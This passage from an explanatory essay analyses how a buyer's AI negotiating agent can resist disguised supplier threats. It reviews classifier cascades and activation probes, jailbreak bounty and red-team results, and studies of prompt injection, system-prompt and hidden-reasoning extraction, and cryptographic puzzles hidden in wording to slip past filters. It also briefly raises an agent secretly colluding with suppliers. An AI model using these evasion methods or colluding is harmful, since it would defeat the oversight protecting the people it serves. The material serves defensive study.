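(The last row assumes that the better judge has the same error rates on all proposals. In practice it would probably do better on the easy ones.)

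The cascade costs a seventh as much as using the better judge on every message, and it refuses very few honest offers. Its weakness is that the cheap classifier misses 5 per cent of threats in this example, and these never reach the second judge, so even a perfect second judge could not catch them. The buyer can lower the first stage's threshold for escalation, but every extra hundred escalations cost 3,000.

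In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier was about a third the size of the large one and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic to it. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer model and better engineering would have cut it by a factor of 3 without a cascade, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier used 77 per cent of the remaining compute, so the researchers looked for a replacement that needed less.

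### The linear probe

They replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

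Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The total *z* is called the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, 3 means about 95 per cent, and −3 means about 5 per cent.

The model already computes its activations to write a reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

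Training the probe was harder because each label describes a whole exchange, whereas the probe has to judge the reply while the model is still writing it. When two conversations start identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 per cent throughout the shared opening, though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's logit averaged over 16 tokens. A position with an averaged logit of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. This lets the probe treat a harmless opening as harmless but heavily penalises confident false alarms. The averaging keeps one odd token from triggering a refusal.

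The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked were linear too, but a spammer could add or remove features directly. Someone writing a prompt cannot set activations one at a time, so the guarantee of a short search does not apply. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output.

### Averaging two kinds of classifier

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, a separate language model trained for the task that reads the text itself. The system then combines the two logits:

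*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(external).

Suppose the system refuses when *z* is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the external classifier gives −1, the total is 0.65 and the system refuses, although a vote between the two would be a tie. If a disguise fools the external classifier into giving −4, the system refuses only if the probe gives more than about 3.3.

Averaging two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes, as with committees of judges. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not used in training. The probe and the external classifier agreed less about which exchanges were most suspicious than two external classifiers did. Adding the probe to the external classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second external classifier.

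This is probably because the probe and the external classifier use different information. Two external classifiers are language models that read the same text and learned from the same examples, so a phrase that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The probe learned from similar examples but reads the internal activations of the model that is answering. That model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer usefully, so its activations may carry the meaning that the wording hides. The researchers measured the difference but did not establish its cause, saying only that the probe "appears to" use complementary signals.

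They also chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to score it, though equal weights did almost as well. A bigger concern is that the attacks were recordings, and nobody had designed them to beat the combination. The three image classifiers that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested also seemed to have different weaknesses until an attack targeted all three, so live attacks on the finished system are a better test.

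The average also applies only to escalated exchanges. If an attack keeps the probe's score below the threshold, it never reaches the external classifier, so it doesn't matter how different that classifier's mistakes are. But the threshold is low enough that the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those escalated. To avoid escalation, an attack therefore has to score about as low as ordinary traffic, and making the probe slightly less certain of harm isn't enough.

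### Four systems compared

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack, or red-team, four versions of its defences. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model compared these answers with those of an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it produced answers to at least six questions with at least half as much detail as the unprotected model's.

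| System | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then average | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

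The clearest gain is in cost, which fell by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier to the final system. According to Anthropic, the final system costs roughly 1 per cent as much to run as Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate fell less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announced 87 per cent drop compares the final system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported for the original system in 2025. Compared with the version of the old design in the table, the rate fell by about 32 per cent. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

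The hours are harder to compare because the figures cover different kinds of failure. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk failures of the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, but nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in enough detail. The final system had one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours, and no attack on it got answers to all eight questions.

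Those 30 hours don't include the time spent by red-teamers who tried and failed. Altogether, the red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, making about 114 attempts an hour. The earlier formula, *c*/*p*, therefore gives an expected 1,736 hours of search per high-risk failure. This is the relevant figure for an opponent deciding whether to start a search. But it is based on only one success, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 310 to nearly 70,000 hours.

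### How strong the evidence is

A single failure is also too few to show that the final system is more robust than the old one. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 13 × 198/695 = 3.7 failures. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none is

*e*^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A system no better than the old one would therefore have done this well about 12 per cent of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which is estimated from 13 failures, raises the figure to about 15 per cent. The evidence of improvement over the two-stage cascade is weaker still. A system with the cascade's failure rate would average 1.7 failures, and would have one or none 48 per cent of the time.

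There is better evidence that the newer systems as a group beat the old one. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 18.6 expected at the old system's rate. If all four systems were equally robust, the newer ones would do this well only 4 or 5 per cent of the time. All three newer systems judge the reply together with the prompt, so the data support that change more than they support the probe. It is reasonable to conclude that the probe saved a great deal of money without any visible loss of robustness.

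Even this assumes that the tests were equally hard, but they differed slightly. The systems guarded different Claude models, which Cunningham and colleagues think mattered little. Before testing the two cascades, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, but others may have made success rarer.

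The bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. It found none in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some with "substantial effort and automated tools". The number of red-teaming hours needed to find a jailbreak thus depends heavily on who is searching.

### Outside tests since January 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more serious result in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that, after months of development work, an automated search produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. AISI does not say which generation of the classifiers it attacked, but recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

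Anthropic has since used the same design, a probe followed by an external classifier, to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, includes interim results from AISI, whose testers got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

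A public bounty on similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two participants each succeeded on one task. Participants could not automate their attempts or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, so a real attacker might do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes about 74 hours of testing by the firm Trajectory Labs, which sent over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. The testers reported 11 partial successes. In ten of them, the testers sent only requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never showed the model the overall objective. Four of the ten led to a working attack, in which a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective.

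### Sending threats for evidence

The Fable 5.1 result resembles the problem of the invented shortage, because what made the requests harmful was not in the text. Anthropic acknowledges that many security tasks can be legitimate work or an attack, depending only on who is doing them and with what authorization. Until it can check this better, it uses a wide "safety margin" that blocks some harmless requests. A buyer that did the same would reject some honest warnings about shortages.

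For threats, a cascade could do better if its second stage has more evidence, not just a bigger model. The first stage can detect that a proposal depends on a shortage, but not whether the shortage is real. Suppose the supplier blames a shortage in 50 messages, and 40 of them are true. If the first stage escalates all 50 to a judge with access to stock records, the judge can catch any lie that the records expose, and the 40 honest messages are only delayed. If the judge is a person, the first stage can escalate only as many messages as that person can read.

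Escalation would probably save a buyer less money than it saves Anthropic. Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with weapons, so a probe can clear them easily. In a negotiation, nearly every message sets conditions or mentions what will happen without a deal. If the first stage in the earlier example had to escalate half of all proposals, the cascade would cost 16,000 instead of 4,255.

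Anthropic's measure of failure is also too lenient for threats. A jailbreak that works on one question is a minor problem if the attacker needs answers to eight, but a supplier may need to get only one threat past the classifier. A test of a threat classifier should count every disguised threat that passes, and by that standard the two narrow successes in the public bounty would count in full. The estimated effort needed to find a successful attack would then be lower than the figures for high-risk failures.

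Threats that the first stage misses are hard to find afterwards. In the earlier example, about 890 of every 1,000 proposals pass, and those 890 contain half a threat on average. If the buyer had the better judge read a random sample of the proposals that passed, it would have to read nearly 1,800 to find one threat. Deliberately attacking the first stage is a more practical way to measure what it misses.

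A supplier can experiment less freely than Anthropic's red-teamers could, which helps the buyer. The red-teamers lost nothing when an attempt failed, but a supplier can lose orders, and it cannot send one buyer 198,000 proposals. As with spam filters, the supplier might avoid both limits by practising on its own copy of the agent. A probe makes that copy harder to build, because the supplier would need the agent's activations as well as the probe's weights, but only if the agent runs on a model whose weights are not public. The buyer usually cannot access the activations of such a model either, so it would depend on the model's developer to train and run the probe.

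## Abstaining and deliberating longer

In a cascade, the last judge always gives a verdict, even when its confidence is low. A buyer's agent could instead abstain when it can't tell a threat from an offer, then ask the supplier for evidence, wait for more information or hand the decision to a person. It could also let the judge reason for longer. Both options take time, and a hostile supplier can make the delay harmful to the buyer.

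### When to abstain

The standard rule for abstaining comes from early research on machines that recognise written characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described when such a machine should decline to name a character, and the same reasoning works for classifying threats.

Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is a threat. If the agent gives in to a threat it loses *L*, so treating the proposal as an offer costs it *pL* on average. If it refuses a good offer it loses *G*, so treating the proposal as a threat costs (1 − *p*)*G* on average. Abstaining costs *d*, the price of the delay, whatever the proposal turns out to be. The agent should choose the smallest of the three, so it abstains when *d* is below both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*, or

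*d*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *d*/*G*.

With *L* = 100, *G* = 20 and *d* = 4, it should abstain when *p* is between 0.04 and 0.8.

| Probability of a threat | Loss if treated as an offer | Loss if refused | Loss if the agent abstains | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 19.6 | 4 | Treat as an offer |
| 0.10 | 10 | 18 | 4 | Abstain |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 4 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 4 | Refuse |

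An agent that couldn't abstain would switch from accepting to refusing at *p* = *G*/(*L* + *G*), or about 0.17. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for losses of any kind, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from abstaining. The example assumes that the check made after the delay is always correct. If it is sometimes wrong, *d* should also include the expected loss from those errors.

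The rule minimises the average loss, but it can still miss most threats. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold gives no guarantee against a high error rate. Suppose a buyer gets 1,000 proposals, ten of them threats, and all ten fall among 333 proposals that the classifier correctly rates at 0.03. Accepting all 333 would lose 1,000, while abstaining on them would lose 1,332, so the agent follows the rule by accepting them and misses all ten threats.

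### Confident errors

An opponent that knows the rule will aim for proposals that the classifier rates just under 0.04, so abstention removes the errors the classifier was unsure about but leaves the ones it was confident about.

This still helps the buyer, because the opponent now has to get below 0.04 instead of 0.17. Suppose one disguise in fifty gets below 0.17 but only one in two hundred gets below 0.04. At a cost of 1 per attempt, the average search costs 200 instead of 50, which is more than a prize of 100 justifies. But abstentions also give the opponent more feedback. When the agent requests evidence, the opponent learns that its proposal came closer to passing than one the agent refused outright.

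A bigger problem is that the ratings stop being accurate once opponents word their threats to get low ratings. Suppose that of every 100 proposals rated 0.03, three are threats. Opponents find a wording that gets this rating and send 20 more threats. Now 23 of 120 are threats, or 19 per cent, and accepting one of these proposals costs the buyer 19 on average. The classifier still rates them at 0.03, so the agent still accepts them. If the buyer notices, it can abstain on the whole group, but this also delays the 97 honest offers, and the opponents can look for another wording.

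*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier tests in which guard models, language models that screen text for harmful content, tended to be overconfident. An overconfident classifier abstains too rarely, even when nobody is trying to fool it.

If an agent abstains and then asks the supplier to explain, the supplier gets a chance to argue. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that language-model judges gave stable verdicts when asked again neutrally but often reversed them when challenged, especially by someone who claimed authority. An agent that abstains should therefore ask for something it can check, such as stock records, rather than the supplier's view of its own proposal.

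### Guarantees against arbitrary inputs

Most guarantees for classifiers assume that new inputs resemble the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one that holds for any inputs, even if the opponent knows the classifier and the training data. It requires a classifier that can abstain and that sees a whole batch of new inputs before answering any of them. Without the batch, an opponent that found a single misclassified input could send it repeatedly, and each copy would look normal on its own.

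The Rejectron algorithm looks for rival classifiers that fit the training data as well as the original classifier but label a new batch differently, and it abstains wherever they disagree with the original. Suppose every offer in the training data mentions a delay of less than 20 hours, every threat mentions a delay of more than 60, and the original classifier puts its cut-off at 40. A batch then arrives with fifty proposals that mention a delay of 35 hours. The original classifier labels them offers, but a cut-off of 30 would fit the training data equally well and label them threats, so Rejectron abstains on all fifty.

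The guarantee limits the sum of two rates, mistakes on the new batch and abstentions on inputs like those in the training data. This sum shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*v*/*n*), where *n* is the number of examples and *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for a single cut-off. With *v* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the formula gives about 1 per cent, leaving out constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning without an opponent would give about 0.01 per cent, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can close this gap.

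One experiment with handwritten letters imitated a spammer by finding letters that a classifier misread and repeating them many times in the test batch. A method that decides separately for each input whether to abstain would fail against this attack. A simple version of the algorithm stayed accurate and mostly abstained on the repeated letters.

A buyer could collect a batch by answering all its proposals on Fridays, though only a company that runs agents for many buyers would see enough of them. The harder assumption to meet is that the correct label depends only on the input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of American law on illegal images, under which legality depends only on the image. But the same message about a shortage can be a threat from one supplier and a warning from another. The researchers also consider cases where even the best rule makes some errors, though their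 guarantee is much weaker there. If the best rule is wrong 4 per cent of the time, the bound on errors and abstentions is of the order of √0.04, or 20 per cent.

Also, the guarantee protects honest suppliers only if their proposals resemble the training data. If a supplier starts offering something new, the algorithm may abstain on all of it.

### Proposals that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) do not need the batch in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In their model, ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an opponent inserts as many others as it likes. The learner labels each input or abstains, then learns the correct label. It makes an error if it mislabels any input or abstains on an ordinary one.

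A learner that had to answer every time could make mistakes forever, even about a single cut-off, because the opponent could keep choosing cases between the highest known offer and the lowest known threat. Goel and colleagues' learner answers an uncertain case only if a mistake would teach it a lot, and otherwise abstains, so it can't make many mistakes. If it knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, its errors over *T* rounds grow roughly as *v*² log *T*. For a cut-off and 10,000 rounds, that is about 9, again leaving out constants. If it doesn't know the distribution, the guarantee covers only a few simple kinds of rule, and the figure is about 300.

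Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for bargaining. The first is that the learner finds out the truth after each round, but a buyer that pays to avoid a shortage may never learn whether there was one. The second is that abstaining on an inserted input is free, but each abstention costs the buyer *d*. With *d* = 4, an opponent that inserts 1,000 borderline proposals costs the buyer 4,000 without causing a single misclassification.

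### Detecting an attack and classifying it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that noticing something odd about an input is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than people often suppose. Suppose a detector labels an original input correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within a distance *ε*. That detector could be used to build a classifier that never abstains and withstands alterations up to *ε*/2.

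In the proof, when the detector rejects an altered input, the new classifier searches all inputs within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for it. The search must succeed, because the original is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, and the detector correctly labels everything it accepts in that range. The search would usually take far too long to run, so the method isn't a practical way to build a classifier.

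Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors for altered images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build, and later tests broke many of these detectors completely. Buyers should be similarly sceptical of a product that supposedly flags every disguised threat but could not correctly label those threats.

The theorem requires a measure of distance, which exists for images and delivery times but has no obvious equivalent for sentences. It also applies to detectors that process one input at a time, so it doesn't conflict with Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which uses a batch of inputs.

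### Giving the model more time

A language model that reasons before answering can spend more or less computation on each case. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes a model harder to fool. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much each one reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect.

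In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text in a marked passage. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Some attacks filled the passage with misleading examples. In others, a second model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model used web pages containing hostile instructions to answer questions.

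In a few cases, a little more reasoning made an attack more successful before further reasoning defeated it. The researchers think the model at first had too little time to work out what the attacker wanted.

Forty red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They produced 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

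| Level of reasoning | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts per success. For a supplier that pays 1 per attempt and a penalty of 2 per detected threat, this would raise the average cost of a search from 31 to about 66. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 successes per level. If attempts succeed independently, the difference between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

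### Ambiguous rules

Extra reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear. In one test, the attacking model had to obtain information related to a harmful request, using any wording it liked. It succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned. It usually reworded the request to remove the sign of bad intent, and answering the new version might not have broken any rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the defending model's policy and the grader, and don't count it as a failure of robustness.

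The model has been compared to a judge who applies a law somebody else wrote. More time helps the judge apply the law, but it doesn't fill the gaps in it. A threat classifier has the same limitation if nobody has told it which baseline to use. When a supplier that has rushed orders for free starts charging for it, a model could reason for an hour and still have no basis for choosing whether to compare the charge with what the buyer expected or with what the buyer was owed. If the buyer tells it to compare every proposal with the delivery dates in the contract, the task becomes much more like an arithmetic problem.

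Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in 12 smaller open models. They cut off or extended each model's reasoning to fixed lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in its input about 35 per cent of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75 per cent with the longest. It resisted attempts to extract a secret from its prompt about 60 per cent of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80 per cent with the longest. More reasoning made no clear difference to how any of the models handled harmful requests.

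### When extra reasoning stops helping

The gains also depend on the model's training. When OpenAI's team tested altered photographs on a version of o1 that can process images, the attacks still succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the most reasoning, compared with 46 per cent with the least. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning can't protect a model that misperceives the input. When they first trained the image-processing part of an open model on attacked images, extra reasoning improved its robustness much more than it did without that training. In one example, the trained model mentioned a weevil's snout 28 times in its reasoning and named the insect correctly, while the untrained model mentioned the snout four times, decided it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

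This implies that longer reasoning is a poor substitute for training on disguised threats. A judge that has accepted an invented shortage as fact may use the extra time to work out how to cope with the shortage instead of questioning whether it is real.

Several tests from 2026 suggest that the effect of more reasoning depends on the task. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used language models to detect attacks, a task closer to threat classification than arithmetic is. Every model tested did better without reasoning, on a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens or a "low" setting, so longer reasoning might have done better.

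Reasoning seems most useful when the evidence is scattered. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful aims into pieces and spread them through long texts. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models responded safely 27.0 per cent of the time with low reasoning effort, 64.6 per cent with medium effort and 80.4 per cent with high effort. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning. A buyer might therefore reserve long deliberation for threats that a supplier has spread over several messages, or for proposals that refer to a long contract.

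The benefit of longer deliberation nearly disappears against an opponent trained to attack the model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model that practised on a series of OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra at medium reasoning. The table shows how often the trained attacker got GPT-5.6-Terra to follow planted instructions at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
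|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Nobody retrained the attacker for the high setting, so even the small improvement there may overstate the protection. The second column is also lower than it would be if every attempt had the same chance of success, since ten independent attempts at 17.6 per cent each would succeed at least once 86 per cent of the time. Some tasks must therefore be easy to attack and others nearly impossible. A supplier facing a similar pattern could give up early on the hard cases, making its search cheaper than *c*/*p* suggests.

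An opponent can fool a more capable judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges were better than other judges at training models to produce good answers. But with enough training, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, still learned patterns that fooled much larger judges, including GPT-4.1.

### Keeping the reasoning private and undisturbed

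Wu and colleagues also measured what happens if the opponent can read the reasoning. With R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning free of planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to under 20 per cent at 16,000. The risk of including something that should be left out grows with length. If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 per cent after 100 tokens and 80 per cent after 16,000. The researchers add that planted instructions in the reasoning are often harmless, since the attacker usually cares only about the final answer, but that leaked secrets are serious.

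A bargaining agent's reasoning may contain the highest price the buyer would pay and the phrase that made a proposal look like a threat. The buyer should hide this reasoning, but hiding it may not be enough. In a public competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Reasoning that can trigger actions is also risky. When Wu and colleagues let a model call simulated tools while it reasoned, the share of cases without an unsafe call fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as the reasoning grew longer.

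The opponent can also try to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a "Think Less" attack that made o1-mini reason less and so make more mistakes, while o1-preview mostly resisted it. They note that the defender can watch for unusually short reasoning. An opponent can also try to lengthen it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that slow models down. A buyer could guard against both by setting a minimum and a maximum amount of reasoning per proposal.

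### Limits on any filter

Some results in theoretical computer science describe harmful messages that no filter of a certain kind can recognise. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a fast filter that screens prompts for a slower, more powerful model. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open, however many computers work on them.

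Their construction relies on there being many ways to phrase an innocent request. Choosing among the phrasings at random would produce ordinary text. The attacker instead chooses them to encode a puzzle whose solution reveals a harmful instruction. The puzzle looks random to anyone who hasn't solved it, so the text still looks ordinary. A specially built model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

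The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The best-known design relies on the assumption that repeated squaring modulo a very large number has no shortcut. Two variants of the proof allow the filter to be as slow as any practical program. In one, the attacker shares a secret key with the model, and the proof needs only one-way functions. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, and the proof needs only public-key encryption. Everyday internet security relies on both of these tools.

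This matters little in ordinary bargaining, at least for now. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model behaves in a contrived way, and a buyer has no reason to use an agent that looks for puzzles in a supplier's choice of words. A threat also has to reach the buyer to have any effect, and one that the supplier hides so well that it takes hours of computation to find won't. The exception would be an agent that secretly cooperates with suppliers, which a buyer should worry about for other reasons.

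A filter much weaker than the agent can miss things that the agent understands. For example, a small classifier might pass a long contract amendment in which the agent later notices an implied threat. Checking the agent's draft reply would help, and so would a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the model's activations. The theorem about prompts covers only filters without such access.

An invented shortage defeats a text-only filter without any cryptography, however long the filter runs.

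### Replying safely without a verdict

The buyer may not always need to know whether a proposal is a threat. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare detection, which means flagging a hostile input, with mitigation, which means giving a correct answer anyway. They prove that for classification, where each input has one correct label, a defender that can do one can also do the other. But they construct a task with many correct answers for which mitigation is possible and detection is not.

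A revised version of the paper from October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss's *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, uses a similar task to show that computation after seeing the input can beat any fixed model. Each correct answer has to carry a long calculation further than the question did. An opponent can feed a fixed model its own answers as new questions until the model has used up the work it did in advance. Encryption prevents the model from detecting how far the calculation has gone. A defender that computes after seeing the input can do the next part of the calculation. If it trained on a million examples, it needs only about the resources that a thousand more examples would take.

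Gluch and colleagues make stronger assumptions than Ball and colleagues. They assume identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. They say their defence is a separate computation, not a model that reasons for longer. Their theorem shows that computation after seeing the input can help in principle, but it gives little indication of whether a given judge would benefit. They cite an evaluation of image defences by Croce and colleagues in which extra computation after seeing the image always made the defence more expensive to run and never improved on fixed defences.

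The distinction between detection and mitigation is still a useful analogy for bargaining. Labelling a proposal is classification, but replying to it is not, because many replies are acceptable. Suppose the supplier blames a shortage and asks for a surcharge. The agent could agree to pay if an auditor confirms the shortage, and otherwise hold the supplier to the contract. That reply suits an honest supplier and gives a dishonest one nothing, without the agent having to decide which it is dealing with. It works only if the supplier will wait for the auditor.

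### Deadlines and expiring offers

A supplier can weaken all these defences by increasing the agent's loss from delay. In the earlier example, where *L* = 100 and *G* = 20, the range in which the agent should abstain shrinks as *d* grows.

| Cost of delay | Abstain when the probability of a threat is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 and 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.04 and 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.16 and 0.20 |
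| 17 or more | Never |

An offer that expires before the check is finished has the same effect as the last row, because abstaining loses the offer just as refusing would. Suppose the agent rates a disguised threat at 0.10. With no deadline, it abstains and asks for the stock records. If the supplier says the terms expire at noon, the agent accepts, because its expected loss is 10 from accepting and 18 from refusing. With the deadline, the supplier can use any disguise rated below 0.17, instead of needing one rated below 0.04.

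Deadlines like this restrict the search for evidence more than the reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, a model can generate 16,000 tokens of reasoning in less than three minutes, but getting records from a warehouse or an answer from a person can take days. A deadline of a few seconds would limit the reasoning too, and QwQ-32B's results with 100 tokens suggest how much that could matter.

The buyer could announce that its agent never accepts a change to the contract in less than three working days. A supplier that knows this gains nothing from a noon deadline, so the buyer should announce the rule before anyone makes a threat. The agent has to follow the rule even when accepting looks better, as it does in the example, because otherwise suppliers will learn that short deadlines work.

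Some honest offers expire quickly, such as a place on a lorry that leaves tonight. Suppose the rule makes the buyer lose ten of these a year, worth 20 each, but prevents three successful threats that would have cost 100 each. The rule saves 300 and costs 200. The net saving grows if most honest suppliers can extend their deadlines once they know about the rule.

The buyer could also make an exception for suppliers that confirm in writing that deliveries will keep to the contract whether or not the buyer accepts the proposal. A supplier honestly offering two-day delivery could easily confirm this. A supplier making a threat would undermine it by doing so, because a buyer who believes that deliveries are safe has no reason to pay to protect them. A supplier with a genuine shortage couldn't give the confirmation, so its proposal would have to wait for the check.

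Replying at a fixed time, such as always on the third day, also keeps the supplier from using the delay to estimate the rating. The supplier could do this if the agent answered clear offers at once and took longer over suspicious ones.

The supplier can still make the harm start before a waiting period ends. On Monday it could announce that deliveries will stop on Tuesday unless the buyer pays. If the buyer waits until Thursday, it will go two or three days without parts, which may cost much more than 4. A buyer that keeps a week's stock or has a second supplier ready can let the deadline pass without running out of parts.

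## Adversarial training: an injury classifier and Go programs

A waiting period gives the buyer's agent time to check a proposal, but it leaves the threat classifier as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training is meant to correct the classifier's mistakes before a hostile opponent finds them. Friendly attackers search for threats that the classifier labels as offers. People correct the labels, and the developers retrain the classifier on those threats along with ordinary proposals. The attackers then repeat the search on the new version.

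### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, on examples as they come. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimise the loss after an attacker has altered each example in the most damaging way:

minimise over *θ*: E[ max over *x*′ in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x*′, *y*) ]

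*θ* stands for the classifier's settings, *x* is an example, *y* is its correct label, *S*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker can produce, *L* is the loss, and E is the average over all examples. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search, and the minimum outside them represents training.

Ordinary and adversarial training can favour different classifiers. Suppose classifier A misses 2 in 100 threats as suppliers usually word them, but an opponent could disguise 60 of the 100 well enough to evade it. Classifier B misses 5, but an opponent could disguise only 20. Ordinary training would select A, while adversarial training would select B. In practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so developers use the worst alteration their own attackers find. If those attackers are weak, the measured loss will be low and the classifier will look safer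 than it is.

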